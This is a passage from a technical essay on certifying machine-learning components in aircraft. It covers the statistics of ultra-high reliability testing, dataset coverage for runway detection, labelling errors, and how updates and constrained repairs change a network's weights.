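The longer test also assumes that the engineers leave the system unchanged. In practice they would correct a fault that could destroy an aircraft, so the system they put into service would differ from the one they had tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad correction could make the system worse by any amount. To be confident that it hadn't, the engineers would have to run the corrected software for a long time without a failure. They could therefore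 lose most of their evidence if the system failed after 2.9 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could instead count the faults they remove as evidence of reliability. With a reliability growth model, engineers record how the failure rate falls with each correction and extend the trend. In one of six programs from an experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would reach 2.8 × 10^-15 after 23 corrections. But finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years on average, because by then the program would hardly ever fail. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

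Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that often cause failures tend to be found first, leaving those that seldom do. They cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

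### Could simulation supply the hours?

Butler and Finelli found one exception to their pessimistic result. If a system receives inputs rarely but engineers can test each one quickly, they can compress many years of operation into a short test. Butler and Finelli assumed that each input takes a tenth of a second to test and that the permitted probability of failure is 10^-9 over ten hours. For a system that receives 10 inputs a second, the whole test is expected to take 1.1 million years. At one input an hour it takes 32 years, and at one a day, 16 months. They thought the exception did not help with flight control, which needs 10 or more inputs a second.

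The exception may be more useful for a model whose dangerous errors last for a whole approach. Engineers could then count each approach as one test, and computers can run simulated approaches much faster than aircraft can fly them. Three billion two-minute approaches contain 3.6 × 10^12 pictures. Ten thousand processors, each handling 1,000 pictures a second, would process them in about four days, not counting the time to generate the pictures.

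*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, says that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But confidence then depends on the trustworthiness of the test equipment and of the "oracle", which is whatever decides if each answer is right. A simulator for a camera model would have to include, at the right frequency, every dangerous kind of situation that occurs more than about once in a billion approaches. If its designers left out a kind of glare that occurs once in a million approaches, the model could pass any number of simulated tests and still fail a thousand times too often in service.

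### What makes a test valid

Even a real flight test only counts if it represents the flying that the system will do. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define a classifier's failure probability in a way that makes this explicit:

*λ* = ∫ *I*(*x*) × *Op*(*x*) d*x*

*I*(*x*) is 1 if the model gets input *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. *Op*(*x*), the operational profile, describes how likely *x* is to be the next input. The failure probability is therefore the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong.

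The same frozen model can therefore have very different failure rates in different places. Suppose a runway detector fails on one in 1,000 approaches into a low sun and never fails otherwise. If 1 percent of the test approaches are into a low sun, engineers will measure a rate of about 10^-5 per approach. On a route where 20 percent of approaches are into a low sun, the rate is 2 × 10^-4, 20 times as high. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody had a method for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

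Bloomfield and Rushby stress that sampling properly from the profile is demanding. Engineers have to know the true profile and draw from it accurately, so using a system "randomly" isn't enough. The oracle must also be correct, which is a serious obstacle for perception because the people who label pictures make mistakes far more often than once in a billion.

The system must also stay the same during and after the test. Freezing the weights helps, but cameras still age and airports install new lights. Retraining produces a different model, and engineers can reuse the old test results only if they can show the change did no harm.

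### Starting with some confidence

All the calculations so far treat the system as a sealed box about which engineers know nothing in advance. For that situation, Littlewood and Strigini derived a simple rule. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance of *m* more is:

*n* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

A system that completes a test without failing has a 50 percent chance of then running without failure for as long as the test lasted, and a 9 percent chance of running ten times that long. If it failed once during the test, the chances are squared, to 25 percent and less than 1 percent.

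Knowing how engineers built the system can improve these odds. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are 95 percent confident that a program has no dangerous faults, as in Rushby's account of possible perfection, then after *n* hours of testing without a failure they can expect another 10*n* hours without one.

The following calculation shows why. Let *c* be the initial confidence that the program has no dangerous faults, and let *q* be its failure rate per hour if it has some. The chance of *m* more failure-free hours is then:

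[*c* + (1 − *c*)e^(−*q*(*n* + *m*))] ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*)e^(−*qn*)]

The engineers don't know *q*, so they use the value that gives the worst result. If *q* were very high, the program would probably have failed during the test, and if it were very low, the program would probably run for the next *m* hours without failing. The worst value is in between, at about one failure in 4*n* hours when *c* is 95 percent and *m* is 10*n*. The table gives the worst-case chance of running for 10*n* more hours without a failure.

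| Initial confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Minimum chance of 10*n* more failure-free hours |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 0% | 0% |

Almost all of the engineers' final confidence comes from what they believed before the test. With an initial confidence of 95 percent, they already thought there was at least a 95 percent chance that the program would never fail, and the test raises this only slightly. Littlewood and Strigini used a different calculation and reached a similar conclusion, that engineers who test a program for only 1,000 hours essentially have to believe beforehand that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing if they are to claim so afterward.

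### Bootstrapping

The tenfold gain lets engineers build up evidence in stages, a method Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. An aircraft type might fly 10^9 hours over its life, but in its first year the few aircraft in service might fly only 10^5 hours in total. To be confident about that year, engineers need 10^4 hours of testing, which is practical. If the year passes without a failure, they have 1.1 × 10^5 hours of evidence, enough to be confident about the next 1.1 × 10^6 hours. After five stages, the total would exceed 10^9 hours.

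*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a similar way of introducing new systems. Operators would expand use only as safe operation accumulated, to keep the risk of an accident acceptable at each stage.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, because early users then take part in an experiment whose risk nobody has justified. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts the method when engineers begin with justified confidence in the system. He also objects that the method exposes early users to more risk than later ones, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it does. In the first year, engineers only have to show that a failure is unlikely within that year. Later they must show the same for a much longer period, which requires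 a lower failure rate.

They reply that this is ethical because the risk is tolerable at every stage and experience then reduces it further. They compare this approach with the British principle that operators should make risks "as low as reasonably practicable".

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what counts as tolerable. If engineers are initially 95 percent confident that a program has no faults, and it then runs for 10^4 hours without failing, its expected failure rate could still be as high as about 2 × 10^-6 per hour, averaged over the possibilities that it has faults and that it has none. This is 2,000 times the limit of 10^-9 for catastrophic failures. A failure in the first year would still be unlikely, because the aircraft would fly so few hours. The method therefore fits the verbal requirement, that nobody expects the failure to occur, much better than the numerical one. To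 bring the worst-case average down to 10^-9, engineers would need about 2 × 10^7 failure-free hours, twice as many as Rushby's fleet would fly in its lifetime.

The calculation also depends on the 95 percent being right. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how wrong a careful pre-service assessment can be.

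If a failure occurs in service, bootstrapping as described no longer applies. Airlines and regulators would investigate the failure and correct its cause. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which such repairs make a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. This supports repairing faults, but it doesn't restore the original claim that there were none.

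### Where a learned model's prior confidence would come from

Engineers get their initial confidence in conventional software from the DO-178C process. If Bensalem and colleagues are right that a learned model for a real-world task has no chance of being perfect, the last row of the table applies, and conservative Bayesian inference gives engineers no guarantee, however long they test.

This standard may be too strict for a model that works with a filter. A runway detector that misses the runway in scattered pictures has faults, but the function as a whole could still be free of dangerous ones if no situation in its operational design domain made the detector fail for long enough to matter. Engineers who were 95 percent confident of that could use the method. But to justify that figure, they would have to rule out every lasting combination of glare, worn paint, shadow and dirt that the model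 might misread, and they can't tell from its accuracy on individual pictures whether such combinations exist.

They might appeal to a good record with similar systems instead. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much such a record is worth to someone with no other information. If a development method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable systems in *n* attempts, the chance that it will succeed again is:

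(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Reaching 95 percent would take 18 successes in a row. Developers of learned models have so far reached only Level C, and only in a few applications, so they have no comparable record for functions whose failure would be catastrophic. The calculation also assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure similarity between programs.

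Dong and colleagues also think the necessary prior knowledge is hard to gather for learned models, and try to supply some of it. They examine small regions around known pictures, estimate how often the model mislabels the slightly altered versions there, and weight the results by the operational profile. This works because, in the real image datasets they use, pictures of different kinds of object are far enough apart that everything in a small region should have the same label. The approach gives engineers more information than test accuracy alone, but it is least informative about situations unlike anything in the data, where persistent errors are likely to go unnoticed.

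The 95 percent for conventional software also rests partly on judgment. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained of little hard evidence for how much the recommended development practices improve the chances of success. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. But engineers who claim high confidence in conventional software can give reasons that they don't yet have for a learned model.

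Without such reasons, they have to rely on the zero-failure formula. If Rushby's fleet flew for a year without a failure, its 300,000 hours would support a rate of about 10^-5 failures per hour, which is the limit for a major failure.

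## Choosing and controlling the data for training and testing

A year of failure-free flying supports even a modest claim only if that year resembled the flying to come. Engineers face this problem twice with a learned model, because they choose both the examples that train it and the examples that test it. Sampling control means deciding which situations go into those two sets and in what proportions, and recording the reasons. Where examples serve as the specification, sampling control partly replaces written requirements. The National Academies committee found that engineers need better tools for stating what the data must contain.

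### From operating conditions to parameters

The work begins with the operational design domain. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, wrote one for a system that finds the runway in pictures from a camera in an aircraft's nose. They started with the geometry of a landing, which takes six parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
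| Distance to the aiming point on the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the approach path | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

They then narrowed the domain. The runway must have painted threshold stripes, nothing may hide any part of it, and the aircraft must be in the approach path of only one runway. They also excluded night, cloud and rain because Google Earth Studio, which made their synthetic pictures, could not render them realistically. The task did not require these exclusions, but they would still apply to any aircraft whose safety case relied on the data. They later added a flight simulator that can render weather. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) allows similar restrictions where data are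 sparse or the model performs poorly, and requires the component to flag any input outside the narrowed domain.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extended the runway work to airports with several runways, which handle 80 percent of commercial traffic. Its dataset covers about 980 runways at 260 airports, chosen from the world's 300 busiest because their satellite imagery was good enough. The dataset therefore represents busy, well-photographed airports, and a small airfield with poor imagery could differ in ways that affect the model's performance.

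### How quickly the combinations multiply

Engineers next divide each parameter's range into intervals, or bins, and decide how many examples each combination of bins needs. Ten bins for each of the six geometric parameters give 10^6 combinations. Repeating these for 980 runways raises the total to about 10^9. Including five kinds of light, five of weather and four of runway surface would multiply that by 100, to about 10^11.

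For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues drew 10 random aircraft positions in each of three distance segments for every runway, about 29,400 in all. They rendered these positions with five image sources and kept about 110,000 pictures after discarding faulty ones. Even if every position fell into a different geometric combination, the dataset would cover less than 3 percent of the million combinations.

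The task is smaller if the pictures only have to cover every pair of values. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of bins, so there are 1,500 combinations to cover. A few hundred well-chosen pictures could cover them. But such a test could miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as a low sun, worn paint and a steep approach.

Another way is to remove combinations that cannot matter. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried this on a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs, divided into bins, gave:

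100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations

They reduced this number in two steps:

1. They ignored the system's previous advice and assumed that the other aircraft flies level. This left 192,000 combinations.
2. They removed states in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, or are too far apart in height to collide in the time left. At the maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft with 10 seconds left can close about 530 feet. Allowing 100 feet for a near miss, any height difference above about 630 feet drops out. This left 76,416.

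The second step is physically sound for an intruder in level flight. The first step removed far more, and it rests on an assumption about traffic. Engineers would have to restore a factor of 288 to cover intruders that climb or descend and the effect of earlier advice.

The group then checked 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data against the reduced list. The data covered 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6 percent. Those simulations were not designed for coverage, but the method lists the missing combinations so that engineers can build new scenarios for them. Full coverage would still show only that each combination had been tested once. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient, since the model may behave wrongly within a tested combination.

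### Checking the proportions

Data can fill nearly every bin and still have the wrong proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) × log(*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*))

*P*(*x*) is the share of cases that should fall in bin *x*, *Q*(*x*) is the share that do, and *D* is zero when the two match in every bin. For the height difference between the aircraft, the data filled about 90 percent of the bins, but *D* was 1.04, twice the researchers' threshold for failure. Most of the data lay within 500 feet, while the intended distribution extended to 2,800 feet in either direction.

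The result depends on the measure used. By a second measure, Cramér's V, the same height data were "good". The chi-squared test, which regulators have suggested, rejected even a parameter whose distribution was almost exactly right, because with so many rows even tiny deviations are statistically significant. The target distributions came from expert judgment, not recorded flights, so a perfect score would have shown only that the data agreed with the experts.

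These measures also do little to detect missing rare events. To keep *D* finite, the researchers treat an empty bin as if it held a millionth of the data. If a situation should make up one case in a million and the data omit it, its contribution to *D* is 10^-6 × log(1), which is zero. The researchers separately require an example in every bin, but they apply both checks to one parameter at a time. A dataset with the right amounts of rain and darkness could therefore pass without including any rainy nights.

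### Keeping the test independent

If engineers set aside a random tenth of their pictures for testing, most test pictures would be nearly identical to a training picture from the same landing, and the model could pass by memorizing the training pictures. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) ask for test data from separate flights, preferably collected by an independent party, and a version history so that anyone can confirm that no test picture was used in training.

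Whether to separate the data by airport as well depends on which airports the model is claimed to handle. Bougacha and colleagues put about half their airports in each set, so their test measures how well a model performs on runways that were not in its training data. If failures depend mainly on the runway, that test has about 490 independent cases, however many pictures it contains. Passing all of them would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the model fails on less than about 0.6 percent of runways. Durand and colleagues instead trained on all 65 airports their cargo airline used, and called this "healthy" overfitting. This is reasonable when the operational design domain is a fixed list of airports, because engineers can then examine every runway instead of a sample. They would need new evidence before using the model at any other airport.

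Repeated testing also gradually makes the test data less independent. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which engineers who find that a model breaks a safety requirement may go back and gather more data. That improves the model, but if they train it on the pictures it failed on, they can no longer use those pictures to test it. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate certification team hold the test set and tell developers only the general nature of the failures.

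### What more data buys

Suppose the data are well chosen and engineers simply collect more. In many experiments a model's error falls roughly as a power of the number of examples, *n*^−*b*. To cut the error from 10^-2 to 10^-9, engineers must then multiply their data by:

(10^-2 ÷ 10^-9)^(1/*b*) = 10^(7/*b*)

| Exponent *b* | Data must grow by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^7 |
| 0.5 | 10^14 |
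| 0.4 | 3 × 10^17 |
| 0.3 | 2 × 10^23 |

At *b* = 0.5, a dataset of 110,000 pictures would have to grow to about 10^19. Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft, taking ten pictures a second throughout every flight, would need a billion years to collect that many.

The best recent measurements come from cars. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network at NVIDIA to predict a car's path three seconds ahead, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They measured exponents of about 0.4, but a plain power law did not fit best. The best fit had a floor:

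error = *ε* + *β* × *n*^−*b*

Their figures show that adding data soon helps little as the error nears its floor. With 8,192 hours of data already in use, improving the predicted end point by 1 percent would take about 4,000 more hours, and improving it by 5 percent would take about 273,000 more. By the same fit, unlimited data would improve it by less than 7 percent. These forecasts may be optimistic, since fits to the smaller datasets underestimated the data needed for the larger gains.

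Part of the error that remained as data was added came from the network's limited size. A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with 63 percent less data. In the terms Bensalem and colleagues use, more data reduces estimation error, while the larger network also reduced approximation error.

Performance in simulated driving, where the model's own actions determine what it sees next, levelled off much earlier. Naumann and colleagues found that the average distance before the car left the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) likewise found that more data did not improve driving indefinitely. However, in a larger study at Waymo, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues used 447,000 hours of human driving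 and found that failures in simulation kept falling as they used more computing for training. Their curve, too, falls towards a constant above zero. For the related curve of training error, they could not tell whether the constant reflected the unpredictability of traffic or limits of their data.

None of these studies measured catastrophic failures, so their exponents do not transfer directly to aircraft. In theory, error can also fall faster, with *b* approaching 1, if the labels contain no mistakes and some network of the chosen type can be right everywhere. It can fall faster still if engineers choose which examples to label. Suppose a model only has to learn the distance beyond which threshold stripes become unreadable. If engineers always label an example at the midpoint of the remaining range, each label halves the uncertainty, and 24 labels reduce it more than ten-million-fold. Much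 of this advantage disappears with dozens of interacting parameters, because the boundary is no longer a single point.

### Generalization bounds

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee about a model's error on new inputs, calculated from its performance on inputs it has already seen. The simplest version takes the best case, in which the model got all *n* examples right. A model with a true error rate of *e* or more would do that with a probability of at most e^(−*en*), where the first e is the mathematical constant. If training could have produced any of *M* different models, the chance that at least one bad model looks perfect is at most *M* times as large. Setting that chance to *δ* gives the bound:

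*e* ≤ (ln *M* + ln(1 ÷ *δ*)) ÷ *n*

A network with 10 million weights, each stored in 8 bits, can take 2^80,000,000 forms, so ln *M* is about 5.5 × 10^7. With 110,000 training pictures, the bound on the error rate is about 500, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 1. Engineers would need about 5.5 × 10^16 pictures, all classified correctly, to bring the bound down to 10^-9. Researchers have derived tighter bounds, for example from how far a trained network can be compressed, but for image networks these typically guarantee error rates measured in percent.

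If engineers freeze one model before they test it, *M* is 1, and the formula requires 3 × 10^9 error-free examples for 95 percent confidence. The arithmetic is the same as for the failure-free flight test. Without assumptions about the inputs, no bound can require far fewer examples, because a dangerous situation with a probability of 10^-9 would probably be absent from a much smaller sample.

The formula also gives the extra testing needed when engineers reuse a test set. If they fix 1,000 candidate models in advance and keep any that passes, ln *M* is 6.9, and the test must be about 3.3 times as long. If they adjust each model after seeing the last result, this simple correction no longer holds. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn that testing several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantees unless engineers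 control it carefully. All such guarantees also assume that inputs in service follow the same distribution as the examples, an assumption that the National Academies committee expects to fail in real applications.

### Rare situations

The slow exponents may partly reflect how rare situations are distributed. Suppose engineers could rank every kind of situation by how often it occurs, and the frequency of the *i*-th kind was proportional to *i*^−*a*. With such a heavy tail, uncommon kinds are individually negligible but numerous enough to matter together. After *n* random examples, the probability that the next one is of a kind not yet seen shrinks roughly as:

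*n*^−(1 − 1/*a*)

If a model can handle a kind of situation only after training on it, its error falls at the same rate. The exponent is 0.5 when *a* = 2 and 0.3 when *a* = 1.43.

Engineers can estimate the unseen share without knowing *a* by using the Good–Turing method, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of examples. If 100,000 recorded approaches included 50 kinds of situation that appeared only once, the chance that the next approach would involve a new kind would be about 5 in 10,000. This estimate depends on how the engineers sort situations into kinds.

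Naumann and colleagues found some sign of this pattern. Lane changes made up 3 percent of their data, and the model improved more slowly on them than on staying in lane, with an exponent of 0.35 against 0.41. Lane changes are still very common compared with the events that matter at 10^-9. Deliberately adding rare cases seems to work better than collecting data at random. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found this for driving.

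### Searching for failures

Engineers can search for dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the simulated surroundings, such as wind or other traffic, and earns a reward for causing a failure through a likely sequence of events. The method finds plausible ways for the system to fail but does not by itself give a failure rate. Durand and colleagues note that it suits systems that make a series of decisions and that nobody had extended it to models that process single images.

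Importance sampling does give a rate. Engineers draw *N* test cases from a distribution *q* that favours suspected trouble, then give each failure less weight according to how much they over-sampled it:

*λ* ≈ (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *I*(*x*) × *Op*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)

As before, *I*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and *Op*(*x*) is the operational profile. Durand and colleagues used a method from this family that also fits a statistical model of where failures lie, which takes little compute, and uses it to choose the next test. They searched only two parameters, distance and the angle of the approach path, and assumed that the angle follows a bell curve around 3° with a standard deviation of 0.3°.

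A hypothetical detector shows the method's power and its weakness. Suppose that in simulation it fails on every approach steeper than 4.5°. On the same bell curve, such approaches are more than five standard deviations above the average, so the failure rate is 2.9 × 10^-7 per approach. To measure that rate within about 9 percent by ordinary sampling, engineers would have to simulate about 450 million approaches. If they spread their tests evenly between 4° and 5° and weight the failures, they need only 1,000. The table shows how the true rate changes when one assumption is wrong.

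| What is different in reality | True failure rate per approach |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9 × 10^-7 |
| Approach angles have a standard deviation of 0.33° | 2.7 × 10^-6 |
| The real camera's pictures defeat the detector from 4.4° | 1.5 × 10^-6 |
| A shadow on the threshold also defeats it, once in 100,000 approaches | 1.0 × 10^-5 |

Increasing the spread in the approach angles by a tenth raises the failure rate almost tenfold, and an error of a tenth of a degree in the simulator raises it fivefold. The shadow has the largest effect, but the estimate would still be 2.9 × 10^-7, with the same 9 percent margin, because the search varied only the angle. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to measure a known danger, but not an unknown one. Engineers could add ordinary random approaches to catch dangers they had not thought of, but by the zero-failure formula, 3,000 of those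 without a failure would only bound the rate of such failures at about one in 1,000.

A model trained on simulated pictures can also learn the look of the simulator. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors on different mixtures of their five image sources. The one trained only on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane pictures but poorly on the other four sources. The one trained on all five did best on average. Diverse training data therefore helps, but all five sources are synthetic, so good results across them are weak evidence that a detector will work with a real camera behind a dirty window. Cappi and colleagues left the comparison of synthetic and real pictures to future work. Durand and colleagues propose flying some of the test points that the search selects, which would check the simulator where its errors matter most.

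Targeted simulation has a clearer use in training, where a model can still learn from imperfect images. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson et al., 2025) trained detectors on a few real images supplemented with simulated ones, then tested them on night scenes, which the real training data lacked. It found that adapting the model specifically to the difference between simulated and real images was useful.

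### Errors in the labels

All these methods need a correct answer for each picture. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues started from a public database of runway corners, which was often wrong by a few metres, and they considered an error of that size at one corner enough to make a label unusable. To correct the coordinates, they viewed each runway from above, marked the threshold stripes by hand in 500 pictures, and trained a second network to find the corners in the rest. This gave much more precise labels. But they labelled both the training and the test airports this way, so any consistent bias in the second network would affect both sets, and the test could not reveal it.

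Labeling mistakes in training data do more harm when they follow a pattern. If annotators choosing between two answers pick the wrong one at random 5 percent of the time, the mistakes largely average out, and engineers can compensate with roughly a quarter more data. If annotators consistently misread a marking that appears in one approach in 10,000, a model that reproduces their labels will be wrong at least that often, and more data labeled the same way won't help.

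Even random labeling mistakes limit how low a failure rate a test can measure. If one in 1,000 labels is wrong, a perfect model appears to fail on one in 1,000 pictures. Engineers can remove these false failures by re-examining each picture where the model and the label disagree and correcting the label if it is wrong. This doesn't catch errors that the model and the labels share, because they produce no disagreement.

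Having several people label each picture removes fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent, because a faint or ambiguous picture is likely to mislead all of them. If three people each mislabeled one picture in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, all three would mislabel the same picture once in a billion. To show by random checks that fewer than one label in a billion is wrong, engineers would have to re-examine 3 billion labels and find no mistakes, using a checker more reliable than the labels.

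## Controlling every change to a model's weights

When engineers correct a bad label or add missing pictures, they have to retrain the model, which changes its weights. The earlier tests were run on the old weights. Adjustment control means ensuring that every change to the weights has only known effects, whether it happens during training, repair or retraining, on the way to the onboard computer, or in flight.

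### How a new weight differs from a new line of code

When programmers correct a conventional program, they can use the recorded links between code, requirements and tests to find what else the change might affect. A neural network's weights have no such links. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron contributes to every answer, so a single test can reach 100 percent structural coverage. Coverage therefore can't show which tests a new weight affects.

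*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives an example of a network with one input and three hidden neurons. For an input of 0.5, the network outputs −0.5, and the target is −0.8 or slightly less. For an input of 1.5, it outputs −1, and the target is between −0.2 and 0. By the paper's equations, raising one weight by 0.6 brings the first output to −0.8. It also moves the second from −1 to −1.9, further from its target, because that weight affects both outputs. Another weight then has to rise by about 1.13 to compensate. A real network has thousands or millions of weights, and engineers can list only some of the inputs that a change to them would affect.

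### Counting what an update breaks

Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative-flip rate is the share of previously correct cases that an update breaks:

negative-flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right)

Average accuracy doesn't show how many cases an update breaks, because it rises whenever the update fixes more cases than it breaks. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates that change accuracy by the same amount, although one breaks 1 case in 10 and the other 3 in 10.

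Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) measured flips on ImageNet in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. They trained a model on half of the 1,000 categories, then trained its successor from scratch on all of them. The old model was wrong on 25.6 percent of pictures from the original categories. They report flips as a share of all pictures from those categories, and the last column converts their figures into shares of the pictures the old model classified correctly.

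| Successor | Error on original categories | Previously correct pictures now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, ordinary training | 28.4% | 12.3% |
| Same size, training that protects old answers | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| Larger network, ordinary training | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Larger network, training that protects old answers | 19.8% | 4.7% |

The larger network with ordinary training was clearly better than the old model, but it gave wrong answers to one in 12 of the cases the old model had gotten right.

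Language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming tasks, the older models had solved between 121 and 296, and their successors failed on 17 to 40 of those, more than 5 percent in every update. These new failures were also hard to predict. On multiple-choice questions, they tended to occur where the old model had been unsure, but on another set of programming tasks, its confidence predicted them little better than chance.

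All these updates replaced a whole model, and the ImageNet ones also added 500 categories, so a small correction should break fewer of the cases the old model handled. But even a tiny rate of new failures matters when a failure would be catastrophic. If a landing function fails once in a billion approaches and an update breaks one in a million of the approaches it used to handle, the new version fails about 1,000 times as often as the old one.

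### Repeatable training

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. Engineers control both with a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Runs that differ only in their seeds produce different weights, and sometimes different levels of safety. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) used an existing method to fine-tune cruise controllers from five seeds to behave more safely. In some runs performance dropped substantially, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in every test.

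Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical weights, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, but (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Training repeats such sums billions of times, and rounding errors in one step carry into the next. To get the same weights again, engineers also have to fix the software versions, the hardware and the order of the arithmetic.

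An auditor can confirm that the recorded data and code produced a model's weights by repeating the training run and getting identical weights. This exact repeatability isn't a safety requirement in itself, because engineers test the finished weights rather than the training process. To interpret the effect of a change in the data, engineers need several runs with each dataset. If they add pictures of wet runways and retrain only once, they can't tell whether the pictures or chance caused the new behaviour.

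According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to document the whole process from raw data through training to the final model, so that investigators can trace an anomaly to its cause. A useful record would include the dataset version, the code and settings, the random seed, the software and hardware, and a checksum of the final weights. It should also list discarded training runs, because choosing the best of many models on one test set makes the test result less reliable.

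### Repair under constraints

The simplest way to repair a model is to continue training it on the cases it got wrong, but this puts no limit on what else changes. Researchers have developed methods that limit these other changes.

In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) repaired a network with two layers of 32 neurons, meant to keep an underwater vehicle within a set distance of a pipe. They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 2,000 regions and ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the vehicle stays safe from every starting point in a region. The verifier proved 141 regions safe, and sample runs found failures in 896. A random search for better weights fixed 730 of the failing regions, but the verifier could no longer prove 9 of the 141 safe. When Lu and colleagues rejected any change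 that caused a failure in sample runs from the proven regions, the search still fixed 730 regions, and the verifier could still prove all 141 safe.

Protecting the proven regions meant fixing fewer failing ones in their other experiment, where a controller had to drive a car up a hill. The unprotected search fixed 189 of 523 failing regions but lost 29 of 366 proofs. The protected search fixed only 123 and lost no proofs. The method also didn't protect everything that worked. For the underwater vehicle, it left unprotected 963 regions that had neither a proof nor a known failure.

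Sotoudeh and Thakur instead turn repair into a set of linear equations and inequalities. They split the network into two copies, one that determines which neurons are active and one that computes the output. If engineers change a single layer in the second copy, the output changes in proportion, so a standard solver can find the smallest change that corrects the output for every input on a list. For some networks, the method can also correct the outputs for all inputs on a line or a flat surface. They tested the method on a collision-avoidance network with about 13,000 weights and an image classifier with about 728,000. But the smallest change in weights is not necessarily the smallest change in behaviour, and the repair may also change the outputs for inputs that aren't on the list.

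In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a list of answers that must not change. They repair one layer of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and require a minimum margin on both the cases to fix and the cases to keep. Their equations are approximate, so they solve them repeatedly and then check the real network. On two text classifiers, the repaired networks gave the right answer in every listed case. For some models, they first fine-tune the layer without constraints and only then record which answers to keep. Engineers couldn't do this with an approved model, because their evidence would apply to the version before the fine-tuning.

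Model size is still an obstacle for methods that rely on a solver. In *RepTran* (2026), one such method for image transformers failed to finish within 30 minutes on 5 of 9 benchmarks. A faster variant finished but overfit the few dozen images used for the repair.

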